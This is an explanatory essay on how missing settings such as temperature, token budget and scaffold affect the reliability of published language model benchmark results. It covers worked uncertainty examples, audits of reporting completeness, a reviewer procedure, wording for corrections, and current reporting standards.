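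Excluding incomplete records is less practical when most records are incomplete. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) covers 5,079 published results on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and 98% lack at least one of the fields it lists as the minimum for reproducibility. Excluding those would leave 104 results, which might come from only a few unusually careful evaluators.

The analyst can always narrow the claim. "Model A is better than model B" can become "model A scored higher in these two runs", which is true whatever the temperature was. If even the narrower claim needs information that nobody has, the analyst can decline to give a verdict. Yang and Chen use the status "metadata-insufficient" for this when the record doesn't establish which set of models the developer chose from.

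### Two models and one missing temperature

In this invented example, model A scores 71% and model B scores 67%, on 2,000 questions each. Model B ran at temperature 0. Nobody recorded model A's temperature, but all the other settings match. If the two sets of questions are independent samples, the 95% interval for the gap, in percentage points, is

4 ± 1.96 × √(71 × 29/2,000 + 67 × 33/2,000) = 4 ± 2.9

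or about 1.1 to 6.9 points. This covers only the luck of which questions are in the benchmark.

Sensitivity runs on a similar model suggest that temperature could shift A's score by up to 3 points in either direction. At temperature 0, A might therefore have scored from 68% to 74%, and the estimated gap could be from 1 to 7 points. Extending the interval by 3 points at each end gives a range of about −1.9 to 9.9 points.

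| Claim | Can the analyst make it? |
|---|---|
| A scored higher than B in these runs, by more than sampling error would easily explain | Yes. This doesn't depend on A's temperature |
| A would score higher than B if both ran at temperature 0 | No. The range includes zero |
| A and B would score the same at temperature 0 | No. A could be ahead by almost 10 points |
| A's temperature caused the gap | No. Nothing shows that it had any effect on A |

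The 3-point figure comes from another model, so the wider range is justified only if A's score is no more sensitive to temperature than that model's on this benchmark, and if the sensitivity runs covered every temperature A might have used. A's single run isn't enough to confirm either condition.

It therefore helps to report how large a shift would change the conclusion. Here, the interval excludes zero as long as temperature raised A's score by less than 1.1 points. A reader with better evidence of temperature's effect on A, such as an old run at two temperatures, can compare that effect with the threshold.

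Adding the two uncertainties end to end gives the safer range when the only evidence about the shift is a limit of 3 points. Some analysts would instead combine them statistically, assuming that every shift between −3 and 3 points is equally likely. The shift then has a standard deviation of about 1.7 points, and the combined interval is roughly −0.4 to 8.4. This interval is narrower because it treats an extreme shift and an extreme sampling error as unlikely to coincide, but it depends on an assumption about the shifts that the limit alone doesn't support.

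Saved answers can narrow the sampling uncertainty. Suppose both models answered the same 2,000 questions, with A alone correct on 240 and B alone correct on 160. A paired analysis uses only the 400 questions on which they differ and gives an interval of about 2.0 to 6.0 percentage points for A's lead. After allowing for temperature, the range is −1.0 to 9.0, which still includes zero. If the same pattern held over 8,000 questions, the range would just exclude zero. More questions would not reduce the 3-point uncertainty about temperature, but rerunning A at temperature 0 would remove it.

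### Missing settings in pooled analyses

A pooled analysis combines results from many evaluations, for example to measure progress over time. Dozens of the records may lack a temperature, and an analyst may be tempted to enter the usual value in all of them.

The value usually assumed for an unknown setting may itself be unconfirmed. According to *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, people widely assume that ChatGPT's interface uses a temperature of 0.7, but OpenAI has not disclosed the details. DeepSeek's documentation gives a default of 1.0 for its API but none for its chat app. An analyst who entered 0.7 for every study that used ChatGPT's interface and 1.0 for every study that used DeepSeek's app would fill the temperature column with unconfirmed values.

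Even a good guess at an unknown setting makes the results look too precise, because the software treats the guess as an observation. Austin, White and colleagues (2021) warn in *Missing Data in Clinical Research* that replacing missing values with the average of the known ones can bias estimates and make confidence intervals too narrow. Entering the same usual temperature in every blank has a similar effect.

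The size of the bias depends on why the values are missing. *Propensity score analysis with missing data using a multi-task neural network* gives the three standard categories, which apply to evaluation records as follows:

- Temperatures are missing completely at random if every run had the same chance of losing its value, as in a disk failure that hit runs indiscriminately.
- They are missing at random, a confusing name, if the chance depends only on recorded information. For example, older runs may have more gaps, but within each year the gaps are unrelated to the temperature.
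- They are missing not at random if the chance depends on something unrecorded, such as the temperature itself.

Settings are probably not missing at random. An evaluator who chooses temperature 0 has a value to write down, while one who keeps the default may never think about it. Careful evaluators are also more likely to set a generous token limit and retry failed requests, so their scores may differ for reasons unrelated to temperature. These claims are inferences about how people work, not measurements.

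An invented example shows how this can make models appear to improve when they haven't. The models in an archive are equally good in 2024 and 2026, and would average 70% at temperature 0. Temperature 1 lowers every score by 4 points. All the runs with a missing temperature used 1, and a smaller share of runs has a missing temperature in 2026. The analyst adds 4 points to each run recorded at temperature 1, but treats the missing temperatures as 0 and leaves those scores unchanged.

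| Year | Runs with no recorded temperature | True average at temperature 0 | Analyst's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 70% | 70.0% | 67.2% |
| 2026 | 10% | 70.0% | 69.6% |

The models' apparent 2.4-point improvement is due entirely to better record-keeping. Leaving out the incomplete runs would have given the correct answer here, because the remaining runs average 70% in both years after adjustment.

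Exclusion fails when the gaps are related to the scores. Suppose two laboratories have each published 20 runs. Laboratory X documents all of them, while laboratory Y documents only the 10 it prepared most carefully:

| Laboratory | Average of documented runs | Average of undocumented runs | Average of all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 72% (20 runs) | none | 72% |
| Y | 76% (10 runs) | 68% (10 runs) | 72% |

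An analyst who drops the undocumented runs will report that laboratory Y is 4 points ahead, although the two have the same average.

Schauer, Lee and colleagues (2022) studied pooled analyses of experiments in which some studies don't report all their characteristics, in *On the bias of complete‐ and shifting‐case meta‐regressions with missing covariates*. They found that dropping the incomplete studies can give unbiased estimates if the chance of reporting a characteristic is independent of the study's result. Otherwise, under the patterns of missing data they modelled, the bias could reach 0.4 to 0.8 standard deviations, which many researchers would call a medium to large effect.

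They also analysed 74 estimates of how well treatments for substance abuse work in adolescents. Only 37 gave the intensity of treatment for both groups. In those 37, the estimated effect of more intensive treatment in the second group was −0.21. In the 41 that reported the second group's intensity, the estimate was 0.16 when the model left out the first group's intensity. Neither estimate differs significantly from zero, and the two models contain different variables, so the change of sign doesn't prove bias. But it shows how much the answer can depend on the way an analyst handles missing values.

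The same problem affects reviews of language model studies. *Applications of large language models in tumor boards*, a review of studies that used the models to help plan cancer treatment, found that structured prompts and document retrieval did better than simple prompts. But only 3 of its 31 studies fully reported model parameters such as temperature, so the review warns that unreported settings could explain part of the difference. If someone guessed the missing settings for the other 28, any conclusion about temperature would mostly reflect those guesses.

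Multiple imputation is a better way to fill gaps when values are missing at random. The analyst fills each gap several times with different plausible values, analyses each completed dataset and combines the results, so the final interval reflects the uncertainty about the missing values. If the values are not missing at random, the plausible values may all be wrong in the same direction.

In that case, the analyst can calculate the result using the extreme values of the unknown settings. If the blanks in the archive example could be anything from 0 to 1, entering 0 for 2024 and 1 for 2026 gives the largest apparent improvement, 2.8 points. The reverse gives a decline of 0.4 points. The range from −0.4 to 2.8 points is less precise than the single figure of 2.4 points, but it includes the correct answer, zero.

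Robustness checks often test only the harmless case, in which results are missing at random. For example, *Benchmark Health Index* (2026), a system for rating benchmarks, simulates incomplete reporting by removing models at random. This shows how much the ratings depend on the amount of data, but not how they would change if developers withheld their weakest results. Removing the lowest-scoring models from one developer at a time would test that.

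### A 10-point discrepancy on GPQA Diamond

Anthropic reported that the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 65% on GPQA Diamond. Epoch AI ran the model 16 times and got an average of 55%, with a standard error of 3 points. Epoch attributed the difference to evaluation settings but noted that evaluators often don't report the prompt and temperature, which makes the exact cause hard to determine.

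Chance is unlikely to explain the 10-point gap. Both scores are for the same 198 questions, and at a true accuracy of 55%, a single run's score would typically vary by no more than about 3.5 points, just over a third of the gap.

This still doesn't show which setting was responsible. Temperature and prompt are the obvious candidates, but the scoring rule could matter too. Epoch AI gives no credit for an answer in the wrong format, which is why the older model Yi-34B-Chat scored 15%, below the 25% expected from guessing. A reader in 2024 could safely have said that the two setups gave different scores, and could have used Epoch AI's 55% to compare the model with others that Epoch AI had tested the same way, but didn't have enough evidence to accuse Anthropic of inflating its score.

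The discrepancy also turned out to be a poor guide to developers' scores in general. Epoch AI later compared published GPQA Diamond scores with its own for the best model it had tested from each of eight developers:

| Model | Published score | Epoch AI's score | Epoch AI's standard error | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7% | 84.5% | 2.2 | +1.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9% | 73.2% | 3.2 | +1.7 |
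| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5% | 71.7% | 3.2 | −0.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8% | 67.0% | 2.8 | +2.8 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5% | 87.0% | 2.0 | +0.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4% | 84.8% | 2.6 | +1.6 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1% | 70.7% | 2.7 | +0.4 |
| Mistral Large | 48.6% | 51.3% | 2.7 | −2.7 |

None of the differences was statistically significant. Mistral had not published a score, so Epoch AI used one from another evaluator that Mistral had endorsed.

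With standard errors of 2 to 3 points, the test would flag only differences of roughly 4 to 6 points or more. It can rule out gaps like Claude 3.5 Sonnet's in many of the other models, but it can't rule out a setting that adds 2 points. It also covers only one model per developer, on one benchmark. A reader can reasonably start by assuming that an unfamiliar published GPQA Diamond score is about right, but the score isn't reliable enough to separate two models 2 points apart.

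### Undocumented choices in a model ranking

The missing information can also concern what the evaluator did after the models had answered. The September 2026 self-audit *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* is a detailed example. Its author, Dipankar Sarkar, had asked eight models to identify the rules and conditions in a set of prompts, repeated each request up to five times, and ranked the models by how consistently they returned the same list. Four choices that he had not properly documented could change the findings:

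| Choice | Effect on the findings |
|---|---|
| Which measurement to keep when two rounds of testing covered the same prompt | Share of cases with perfectly consistent lists is 27.6% or 20.5%; results change for four of the eight models |
| Whether "stable" means within 0.05 list items of the long-run average or within 5% of it | 50 or 80 of 98 cases become stable before the last run |
| Whether a case can become stable on its very last run | The test always passes there, so no case could ever count as unstable |
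| How long to wait for a response | A 60-second limit may be why DeepSeek and Zhipu models looked inaccessible |

The first choice changed the study's headline figure by 7.1 points and three models' ranks. Both rules for combining the rounds are defensible. One uses the round with the larger budget, while the other keeps the earliest measurement and uses later rounds only to fill gaps. Sarkar had applied the second rule at some point without recording it.

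Sarkar found most of these problems by comparing the code with its documentation and reanalysing 293 saved outputs. He first compared the two merging rules by replacing only one row of the table, which suggested a shift of 4 points. When he recalculated the whole table under each rule, the shift was 7.1 points. A sensitivity analysis therefore has to rerun the complete calculation, because changing one number by hand can miss its effects on other numbers.

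The time limit was harder to investigate because the provider had retired the DeepSeek and Zhipu models. Sarkar instead tested 11 models that the provider still offered. One took 77.7 seconds to answer, so the original program would have recorded it as a connection failure. The time limit is therefore a plausible but unproven cause, and Sarkar withdrew the claim that the two developers' models were inaccessible.

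The evidence supports naming the least consistent model in the group, but not the most consistent. When Sarkar repeatedly resampled the prompts, the least consistent model stayed last 99% of the time, while the top two each kept their places only 68% of the time.

### Wording for papers, tables and corrections

A report should state a known problem next to the result it affects. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models succeeded on a cybersecurity test. The next sentence explains that the models' cyber safeguards were off, so the results don't reflect how they perform in public use, where safeguards are on.

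AISI also disclosed a setup error, which Mathur quotes in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. A misconfiguration gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI had intended, although they still had no login credentials. AISI says the models therefore started as if someone had already broken into the network, and that it will fix this in future versions. Readers learn what went wrong, how far it extended and how to interpret the result. AISI doesn't guess how the models would have done without the extra access.

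The phrase "every completed run" is equally careful. According to Mathur, GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while an unrelated infrastructure problem cut its twelfth short. Writing "every run" would have concealed the interrupted one.

An unknown setting needs the same treatment, plus a note of where the evaluator looked for it. For the two-model example, a methods section could say:

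> Model A scored 71% and model B 67% on 2,000 questions each, a difference of 4 points (95% interval 1.1 to 6.9). Model B ran at temperature 0. Model A's temperature is still unknown after we checked the results file, the saved requests and the code, and asked the original evaluator. In sensitivity runs at temperatures from 0 to 1, a similar model's score shifted by up to 3 points. If model A's score shifts by no more than that, the difference with both models at temperature 0 is between −1.9 and 9.9 points. We therefore do not claim that model A would score higher at the same temperature.

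The sentence that begins with "If" is the one most likely to disappear in editing, and without it the range looks like a measurement of model A. Table footnotes have less space, but they can keep the assumption:

> † The temperature is unknown. The score could differ by up to 3 points at temperature 0, assuming model A is no more sensitive to temperature than the similar model we tested.

If the evaluator has already published a guess as a fact, a correction should give the old entry, the reason it was wrong and the effect on the conclusions:

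> Correction, 4 December 2026: We listed model A's temperature as 0 because that value is common, but no record from the run supports it. The entry now reads "unknown". Model A's score of 71% is unchanged. We withdraw the statement that model A outperforms model B at temperature 0, because the evidence does not establish it. The original table is still available as version 1.

A note that reads "We have updated the table for clarity" would be misleading here, because readers who had relied on the withdrawn statement would have no reason to look again.

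## Checking a published evaluation and deciding what to require

Anyone judging another team's evaluation starts with a score and an incomplete description of how the team got it. They have to work out which settings matter, find the ones that are public and decide whether the missing ones could change the conclusion. Editors, leaderboard maintainers and regulators also have to decide how many missing settings to accept.

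### A procedure for reviewers

It is quicker to start from the claim than from a standard list of fields:

1. Write the claim in one sentence and list the settings it depends on. "Agent A fixes more bugs than agent B" depends on both agents' scaffolds, token budgets, numbers of attempts, excluded tasks and network access. "Agent A can fix some of these bugs" depends on far fewer settings.
2. Look for each setting in the paper, the appendix, the code and any published logs. Save a quotation and its location for every value you find.
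3. Score each setting as present, partial or absent under written rules. Leave out settings that don't apply.
4. Ask the authors about everything partial or absent. Until they confirm that no record exists, call the setting "not found" and not "unrecorded".
5. Decide whether any remaining gap could overturn the claim.

Identifying exactly what a claim refers to can change where the reviewer looks. *Evaluation Cards* gives the example "GPT-5 achieves 0.994 on MATH", a mathematics benchmark. The score is actually for MATH-500, a subset of the benchmark, and comes from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. The reviewer therefore needs Artificial Analysis's settings rather than OpenAI's. These include reasoning effort and the output cap, but not temperature, because GPT-5 doesn't accept that parameter.

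Reviewers need to check both the paper and the code. Moghadasi and Ghaderi scored benchmark papers for disclosure, using a check they designed to take about an hour per paper. They found more relevant detail in the repositories than in the papers for MLE-bench and OSWorld, but more in the paper for Mind2Web. A repository can change after publication, so the reviewer should read the version from around the date of the run.

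The scoring rules need to be specific, because two careful people can score the same sentence differently. Moghadasi and Ghaderi gave 0 for absent, 0.5 for partial and 1 for disclosed. The SWE-bench paper says every model used greedy decoding and wrote one patch per problem. It got 0.5 for inference settings, partly because it doesn't name the software that served the open model. The AgentBench paper omits the same information but got 1, because it gives a temperature of 0 and a single pass per task. Moghadasi and Ghaderi acknowledge that the second score was borderline. A stricter rule would call a setting present only if a reader could enter it in a new run without guessing.

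An audit also needs a rule for when to mark a field "not applicable". The SWE-bench paper tests models directly, without an agent scaffold, and scored 0 for its harness description, which brought its average over five fields to 0.20. If the auditor had marked that field "not applicable", the average over the other four would have been 0.25.

### A worked review

In this invented example, Examplelab releases a model called Heron 2 and announces that it solves 71% of the tasks in a bug-fixing benchmark, 4 points more than Heron 1. A reviewer lists seven settings:

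| Setting | What the reviewer finds | Score | What the authors reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model snapshots | Both names, in the appendix | Present | (not asked) |
| Scaffold | A link to the repository, without a commit | Partial | The commit, which was the same for both models |
| Reasoning effort | "High" for Heron 2, nothing for Heron 1 | Partial | Logs that show "high" for both |
| Token budget | Nothing | Absent | 5 million tokens per task for Heron 2 and 2 million for Heron 1 |
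| Attempts | "pass@1" | Partial | Four attempts per task, averaged |
| Excluded tasks | "288 of 300 tasks" | Partial | The same 288 for both models; the names are confidential |
| Temperature | Neither model accepts one | Not applicable | (not asked) |

The reply about the token budget changes the verdict because agents often solve more tasks with more tokens, so the larger budget could account for some or all of the 4 points. The reviewer should ask for a rerun at equal budgets, or for a narrower claim about the two models at the budgets Examplelab used.

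An average of the scores would have hidden this. The six applicable settings averaged 0.50 before the authors replied and 0.92 afterwards, when only the excluded tasks were still scored as partial, yet the claim looked weaker after the reply. A disclosure score measures how much a reader can check, and those checks may weaken the claim.

If the authors don't answer, the review should say so and give the date of the question. It shouldn't call the setting unrecorded, because the value may be in a log on someone's laptop.

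### What the audits counted

Several research teams have applied checks like these to many publications at once:

| Audit | Material | Method | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Evaluation Cards* | 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and metric | Program, from database records | 96.5% lack at least one minimal field |
| Batzner and colleagues | Results in 31 source formats | Program, from database records | 23% of rows give a temperature, averaged over formats |
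| Pattnayak and Bhatia | 55 papers on multi-step systems | People, from papers, appendices and linked code | 75% lack randomness controls |
| Moghadasi and Ghaderi | 12 papers that introduced benchmarks | One person, from papers and repositories | Mean disclosure of 0.38 for eight agent benchmarks and 0.66 for four static ones |
| *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance* | 85 software engineering papers from 2024 | People, from papers | 34% report the temperature |

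These percentages aren't comparable, since each audit defines "missing" differently. The two largest also can't distinguish a setting that nobody published from one that nobody copied into the database. *Evaluation Cards* takes its run data from Every Eval Ever, where about 71% of the runs come from the paper-reading site alphaXiv. If an importer copies only the score from a results table, the temperature field stays empty even when the paper's appendix gives the value.

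The 71% doesn't apply directly to the version of Every Eval Ever that Batzner and colleagues describe. alphaXiv alone supplied roughly 163,000 results to that version, more than the 101,955 that *Evaluation Cards* analysed in total, so the two datasets must have different mixes of sources. But any record made from a results table can have the same kind of gap.

*Evaluation Cards* reports that, for agent benchmarks, the fields for the evaluation plan and the limits on the agent are missing from 100% of the results in the database. Some evaluators do publish such limits, as Epoch AI does for SWE-bench Verified, so the database's import process probably doesn't fill those fields.

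The same is true of its finding that the median benchmark has only 10.7% of its documentation fields filled in, or three of 28. Many of the fields come from separately generated benchmark cards, and only 211 of the 635 benchmarks have a matching card. The median benchmark therefore probably has no card, and those fields would be empty however well its creators had documented it.

*Evaluation Cards* found no temperature for 93.9% of its results. To estimate how many of those temperatures were in fact published, someone could draw 100 random records with no temperature and look for the value in the original papers and code. If, hypothetically, the search found the temperature for 30 of the 100, the share of results with no published temperature would be about 66% (95% interval roughly 57% to 73%), which is still a serious gap but much smaller than 93.9%.

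### Which fields count as minimal

*Evaluation Cards* requires a temperature and a maximum output length for every result. For agent benchmarks, it also requires the harness, evaluation plan and limits. The temperature requirement is unfair to evaluators of models that don't accept a temperature setting, because they have no value to report.

Removing the requirement would barely change the share of results with at least one gap, though. That share would fall from 96.5% to no lower than 95.6%, because 95.6% of the results are missing the maximum output length. The required list also leaves out the prompt and the run date, so a result can pass this check and still be impossible to repeat.

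The comparison between developers and independent evaluators is more informative because it covers the same models and benchmarks. For 180 model-benchmark pairs that both groups reported, developers' records contained 0.0% of the required settings and independent evaluators' contained 16.6%. These pairs make up less than 0.4% of all pairs in the data and were not chosen to be representative.

The gap may also come from file formats, because Every Eval Ever's converters take settings straight from harness logs. If independent evaluators publish such logs more often, their records will be more complete even when developers wrote down the same settings. The gap would then still be a reason for developers to publish logs, but it would be weaker evidence that they leave temperatures out of their reports. Independent evaluators' records are also incomplete, with five of every six required values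 missing.

The 23% figure from Batzner and colleagues weights every format equally, however few rows it has, so it doesn't mean that 23% of published results include the temperature setting.

### Audits by human readers

Pattnayak and Bhatia's readers searched the papers, appendices and linked repositories, so a poor import can't explain their results. However, their rule for randomness controls was strict: they coded unclear cases as missing, along with any single run without a seed. An evaluator who openly reports "one run, no seed" therefore still counts among the 75%, so the figure mixes poor reporting with a decision not to repeat the run.

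Pattnayak and Bhatia judged missing prompt templates to be the main obstacle to repeating the evaluation in 40% of the papers, and uncontrolled randomness in only 10%. A reviewer who can request only one item should usually request the prompts.

The data also have an unexplained inconsistency. Randomness controls were missing from 10 of the 20 papers that Pattnayak and Bhatia used for their reconstruction test. If about 41 of all 55 papers (75%) lacked them, then 31 of the other 35 (89%) must have lacked them too. Such a large difference between 50% and 89% would be unlikely if they had picked the 20 at random. They describe two people coding every paper, but their appendix documents double coding only for the 20. The 75% is best read as "most of these papers".

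The results show why reviewers should open the code. In the main audit, 64% to 72% of the papers in the three largest categories had generation prompts. In the reconstruction test, which allowed only the paper and its appendix, none of the 20 papers had a complete prompt. Some of the prompts were probably in repositories, though the two tests may also have applied different standards.

Moghadasi and Ghaderi's averages suggest that agent papers disclose much less than papers about static benchmarks, which ask fixed questions without tools. The separate fields tell a different story about sampling settings:

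| Field | Agent benchmarks | Static benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark version, subset and grader | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Scaffold and environment | 0.44 | not applicable |
| Inference settings | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Cost | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| Breakdown of failures | 0.31 | 0.62 |
| Mean score | 0.38 | 0.66 |

Agent papers did slightly better than static-benchmark papers on inference settings. The gap between their averages comes from cost, benchmark details and failure counts. The scaffold field, which static benchmarks don't have, raises the agent average, which would be 0.36 without it, although Moghadasi and Ghaderi suggest that the field lowers it.

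Part of the difference in cost scores may be due to inconsistent scoring. The paper on MBPP, a static coding benchmark, got full marks for reporting training compute and carbon emissions. The SWE-bench paper also reports training compute but got 0 because it gives no cost for running the evaluation. If MBPP had also received 0, the static average would be 0.59.

One person scored the papers in a single pass, and Moghadasi and Ghaderi expect that a second auditor could reasonably change two or three scores, which matters with only 12 papers. These papers introduced the benchmarks, so the 0.38 doesn't describe later model releases that report agent scores.

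### Attempts to repeat commercial model studies

For counts of specific settings, *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance* is more useful, because the researchers read each paper for them. Their 85 papers came from two leading software engineering conferences in 2024:

| What the paper reports | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Which model it used | 77 | 91% |
| Prompts or prompt templates | 50 | 59% |
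| Temperature | 29 | 34% |
| How it handled the limit on input length | 22 | 26% |
| Top-p, top-k or similar settings | 14 | 16% |

The other eight papers wrote only "ChatGPT" or "LLM", so a reader can't tell even which model they tested.

The researchers also examined the code for 18 papers that seemed complete enough to rerun. Fifteen of the 18 code packages set a temperature. These were among the best-documented studies, so this result isn't directly comparable with the 34%, but it does suggest that a temperature missing from a paper is often in the code. Ten of the 18 packages didn't specify the exact model version.

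Only five of the 18 studies would run. The researchers repeated each one up to 30 times, with a spending limit of $500 per study. They partly reproduced two of the five and fully reproduced none. They did not contact the original authors, in case doing so biased the replication. That is sensible for an independent test, but the authors might have supplied some of the missing files if asked.

The largest discrepancy came from a study of translating code between programming languages, which had reported that GPT-4 translated 79.9% of Python programs successfully. In 15 repetitions, the success rate had a 95% interval of 45.6% to 55.3%. The original study hadn't given the version of GPT-4, so the researchers repeating it used one from June 2023. The model version or something else in the setup could explain the gap, but it's impossible to tell which from the surviving records.

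A successful reproduction can also be weak evidence. In one of the two partly reproduced studies, where models looked for security flaws, the published precision of 75.2% fell within the range of the new runs. But that range went from 50% to 82%, so almost any plausible published value would have fallen within it.

More complete sampling settings wouldn't have fixed the problems in most of the 18 studies. Six had incomplete files, six had unspecified or conflicting package versions, five had faulty code and five used models that have since been retired. Some had several of these problems. A reviewer with time to run the code will learn more from one attempt than from a long list of parameters.

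*Large Language Models for Software Engineering* (2025) supports this on a larger scale. It audited 640 papers and found persistent problems with running code, recording versions and getting access to what the code needs. It also found modest progress in recent years, which it attributes partly to the reproducibility policies of leading conferences and journals.

Medical studies have similar gaps, as the review of language models for planning cancer treatment found.

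### Requirements in late 2026

Most of the rules for reporting evaluations are voluntary, and those that aren't usually let evaluators leave a setting out:

| Document or scheme | Is it binding? | Unknown or withheld settings |
|---|---|---|
| NIST AI 800-2, initial public draft | No | No penalty for leaving them out |
| International network's guide for evaluators | No | No penalty for leaving them out |
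| STREAM reporting standard | No | No penalty for leaving them out |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | No, although the AI Act behind it is law | Public summaries can leave out sensitive commercial information |
| NeurIPS paper checklist | Yes, for papers submitted to the conference | Authors can answer "no" or "not applicable" and explain why |
| ACM's "reusable" badge | Only for authors who want the badge | Code and data should be complete |
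| Every Eval Ever | Only for contributors, and only for a few basic fields | Contributors leave out what they don't know |

NIST, the US standards agency, released a draft of AI 800-2 in January 2026 and took comments until the end of March. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes the draft as a set of preliminary practices that developers, companies that deploy AI and independent evaluators can use voluntarily. It covers choosing a benchmark, running the evaluation, and analysing and reporting the results. In *NIST benchmark reliability*, a comment on the draft, Princeton researchers urge the agency to make reliability a separate evaluation objective alongside accuracy. An evaluator who followed that advice would have to report repeated runs.

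NIST is still adding to this guidance. On 24 November it published a draft, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), on another kind of evaluation, which measures how much AI improves people's performance. NIST invites comments on the draft until 22 February.

The *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026), the guide from the international network of government bodies, doesn't cover how to interpret results. It also leaves problems specific to agent evaluations, such as scaffold design, to other documents, including NIST's draft. Someone who evaluates agents using only the network's guide will therefore miss several of the settings with the largest known effects.

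Batzner and colleagues point out that the EU's AI Act requires reproducible risk assessments, but evaluation software lacks the common formats needed to produce them. Developers can voluntarily use the code of practice to show that they comply with the Act. A regulator may see more than the public does, so a setting missing from a public summary could still be in the developer's report to the EU's AI Office.

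STREAM is a proposed standard for how developers describe evaluations in their model reports, and initially covers chemical and biological risks. Conference checklists are broader but often focus on a different stage of the work. According to Moghadasi and Ghaderi, the widely used Machine Learning Reproducibility Checklist covers training, including seeds and hardware. An author could complete it without saying how they queried a commercial model.

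### Displaying gaps or refusing results

*Evaluation Cards* is the clearest example of a permissive system. It accepts incomplete records, lists the missing fields beside each score and sets no pass mark. Its developers argue that earlier forms and checklists were a heavy burden on evaluators, who never widely adopted them. They interviewed 12 people from nine organisations, whose feedback was generally positive. One said that the system saved a huge amount of time when reviewing results. This suggests that readers like the system, but it doesn't show that evaluators report more because of it.

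The system also isn't as neutral as its developers intend. It gives each benchmark a completeness score between 0 and 1, and readers will compare those scores even if nobody calls them grades. Its plain-language view can display the message "How this model was prompted during testing is not documented". That is false if the prompt is in the paper's appendix, whereas "We have no record of the prompt" would still be accurate.

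*Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance* recommends that conferences and journals work towards stricter rules that require publication of code, data and a full list of software components, with exceptions for cases such as sensitive data. For agents, *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* lists the minimum set of fields that every benchmark submission should disclose. It argues that omitting any of them makes it hard to separate the model's effect from the harness's.

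Low uptake of voluntary schemes supports this position. At one of the two software engineering conferences, seven of the 108 papers with language model experiments had an ACM badge, and at the other, 11 of 78 did. In Every Eval Ever, where naming the platform that served the model is optional, at least 98% of results don't name it.

But checking at publication has limits. About a year after reviewers awarded the "reusable" badge to 16 papers, four of them had incomplete files, three had code that didn't work and one had inadequate instructions. The researchers couldn't tell whether the original reviews had missed these problems or the packages had stopped working since. Most of the packages they looked at hadn't changed, but the outside software those packages relied on could have.

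Moghadasi and Ghaderi found omissions but no false statements about settings in the 12 papers they audited, so they would rather have harnesses save this information automatically than have reviewers chase it. A leaderboard could ask for a machine-written file with every submission without waiting for the rest of the field to agree. That would help with new runs, but it can't recover settings from old ones.

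### Objections to strict rules

The objection that recording settings takes too much work is much stronger for old results than for new ones. Tracking down the settings of a three-year-old run can take days, and the model may be gone. For a new run, the harness can write the header with almost no extra work. A rule that applies only to runs after a certain date therefore avoids most of the problem. Reviewers also need time to check the headers, although a program can check most fields before a person sees the submission.

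A company may also want to keep its product's scaffold or system prompt secret, and a strict rule requiring disclosure could push it to publish no scores at all. The rule can allow "withheld" as an entry and restrict what the company claims. If the scaffold is withheld, the score measures the product as a whole, and the company shouldn't present it as evidence about the model alone. Few developers could make a similar case for withholding the output cap or the number of attempts.

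The need to keep test questions secret is a weaker objection to publishing a run header, because hardly any of its settings reveal the questions. The evaluator can give the questions and transcripts to one trusted reviewer under a confidentiality agreement. The public then has to trust that reviewer, which is worse than being able to check the evaluation directly but better than relying only on the developer.

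The hardest objection to answer is that authors will fill in fields just to comply, because a stricter rule makes this problem worse. An author who must report a temperature to get a paper accepted has a reason to write 0 even if the actual setting is unknown. Moghadasi and Ghaderi's validation program would accept even a temperature of 999, since it checks only that the value is a number. Asking for a saved request as well as the value makes it much more work to fake an entry.

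Spot checks also help. If 10% of the headers submitted to a conference contradict their own logs, organisers who check 30 at random have a 96% chance of finding at least one that does. They would still miss most of the other faulty headers, so the checks work mainly by making authors less willing to guess.

### What to require

The two positions conflict less if archives and publishers have different rules. An archive should accept a result with unknown settings. Before accepting a claim based on that result, a conference, leaderboard or regulator can require the settings the claim depends on, and ask for a narrower claim if they aren't available.

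For new runs, it is reasonable to require a header generated by the harness that covers at least the tier 1 settings. "Unknown" should be acceptable if the provider doesn't disclose the value or the evaluator can explain what went wrong. It is hard to justify for a setting the evaluator chose, such as the number of attempts, when the harness could have saved it.

The permissive approach is better for old results. Authors should have a chance to supply missing settings, and the record should show which ones they couldn't find. A 2023 paper that doesn't report temperature can still be evidence that a model solved a task, though it is poor evidence for a 2-point lead over another model.

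The requirements should also be stricter when more depends on the result. A blog post comparing two models needs only a short run header and a clear list of unknown settings. If a government or company will use the result to decide whether a model is safe to release, an unknown token budget or scaffold is a good reason to insist on a new run.
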